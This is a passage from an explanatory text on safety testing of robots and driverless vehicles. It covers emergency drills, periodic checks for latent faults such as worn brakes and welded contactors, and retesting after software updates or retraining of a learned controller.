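Remote staff need drills as well. During the San Francisco blackout, a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, a delay that a test call to the emergency line at a quiet time would not have revealed. In a realistic drill, the control centre receives several hundred simulated requests from cars before someone calls the line. Fire crews should practise on a powered car with its network link down, because they most need the chocks and the cut-off cable when a remote operator can't help.

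Drill results need the same statistical caution as other test results. Even if five teams all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 45%. Drills are mainly useful for exposing mistakes, and a drill in which everything goes smoothly may have been too easy.

### Periodic checks for latent faults

A machine that passed every test when it was new can lose its protection without any visible sign. A worn brake, a dirty sensor or a welded contactor does no harm until somebody needs it. If such a part fails at an average rate λ and only a check can reveal the failure, the part is out of order for about half the interval τ between checks. The chance that it does not work at a random moment is roughly

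*q* = λ × τ / 2

Suppose the hospital robot's brake fails on average once in ten years. With one check a year, *q* is 5%, so in a fleet of 20, on average one robot is driving with a failed brake. Monthly checks reduce *q* to 0.4%, and daily checks to about 0.01%.

Daily checks are practical if the robot carries them out itself. Each morning at its charging station, it can apply its brakes and push against them with 50 newtons, 1.5 times the force needed to hold it on a five-degree ramp. If the wheels turn, the robot stays out of service.

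Redundancy makes such checks more important. If one of two contactors has welded shut, the other still stops the robot, so an ordinary stop test will pass. The check has to open each contactor separately and confirm that the current stops. Safety controllers also monitor the contacts, but they can detect a weld only when the contactors switch. If that happens only when someone opens a gate, and people open the gate once a year, the controller can detect the fault only once a year. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocked guards, therefore requires guards that people rarely open to be tested at least once a month at the highest performance level and at least once a year at the level below.

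Automatic checks miss some faults. Somebody may have moved the light curtain, taped over a sensor, or stacked boxes that block the scanner's view of the floor. A technician should also measure the stopping time, because brake wear lengthens it long before the brake fails.

### Retesting after an update

A software update can invalidate earlier test results. Repeating 300 trials at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which is practical once a year but not once a week. Testers therefore usually repeat only the tests for the parts of the machine that the update can affect, plus a short fixed set after every update. For the hospital robot, the fixed set should test the latch, a reset attempted while the cause of the fault is still present, and the discarding of old commands, because a programmer can break the small pieces of logic behind these functions while working on something else.

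With a learned controller, that analysis hardly works. Retraining changes thousands or millions of parameters, and a model retrained to recognise wheelchairs better may become worse at recognising kneeling people. The team has to treat the retrained model as a new component and repeat every test that involves it. Earlier test results remain valid for stops that bypass the model, which is another reason to build them that way.

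Regulators have not settled how often to re-examine a system after approving it. A Dutch proposal of 22 October 2026 would regulate AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's internal processes, including how it controls changes and monitors vehicles in service. One claimed advantage, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, is that authorities would not have to approve each model update again. Frequent approvals could delay urgent corrections, but an audit of the process would not reveal that a particular update lets the car move during a reset. The manufacturer could repeat a short, public list of stop and restart tests for every update and keep the results on file for the auditor to check. These tests would take little time.

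Settings need the same care as programs, since wrong thruster settings helped to destroy Hitomi. Changes in the surroundings need it too, such as a new floor covering or, as Banerjee and colleagues found, a smaller hole.

Recorded stoppages make good test cases. If the fleet has stored the sensor data from 500 real stops, the team can replay them through the new software overnight and review every case where it would have acted differently. Replay cannot show what would have happened next, because the porter in a recording doesn't react to the robot's new movement. A gradual release can provide some of that information. If two of the 20 robots run the new version for a week and each stops five times a day, the team sees 70 real stops before the others switch.

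Installing an update also needs a test. An update usually restarts the computer, and it may arrive while the robot is in a latched stop at the door frame, with a porter's hand on the wheel. The tester should send an update during a latched stop and check that the new software starts in the latched state.
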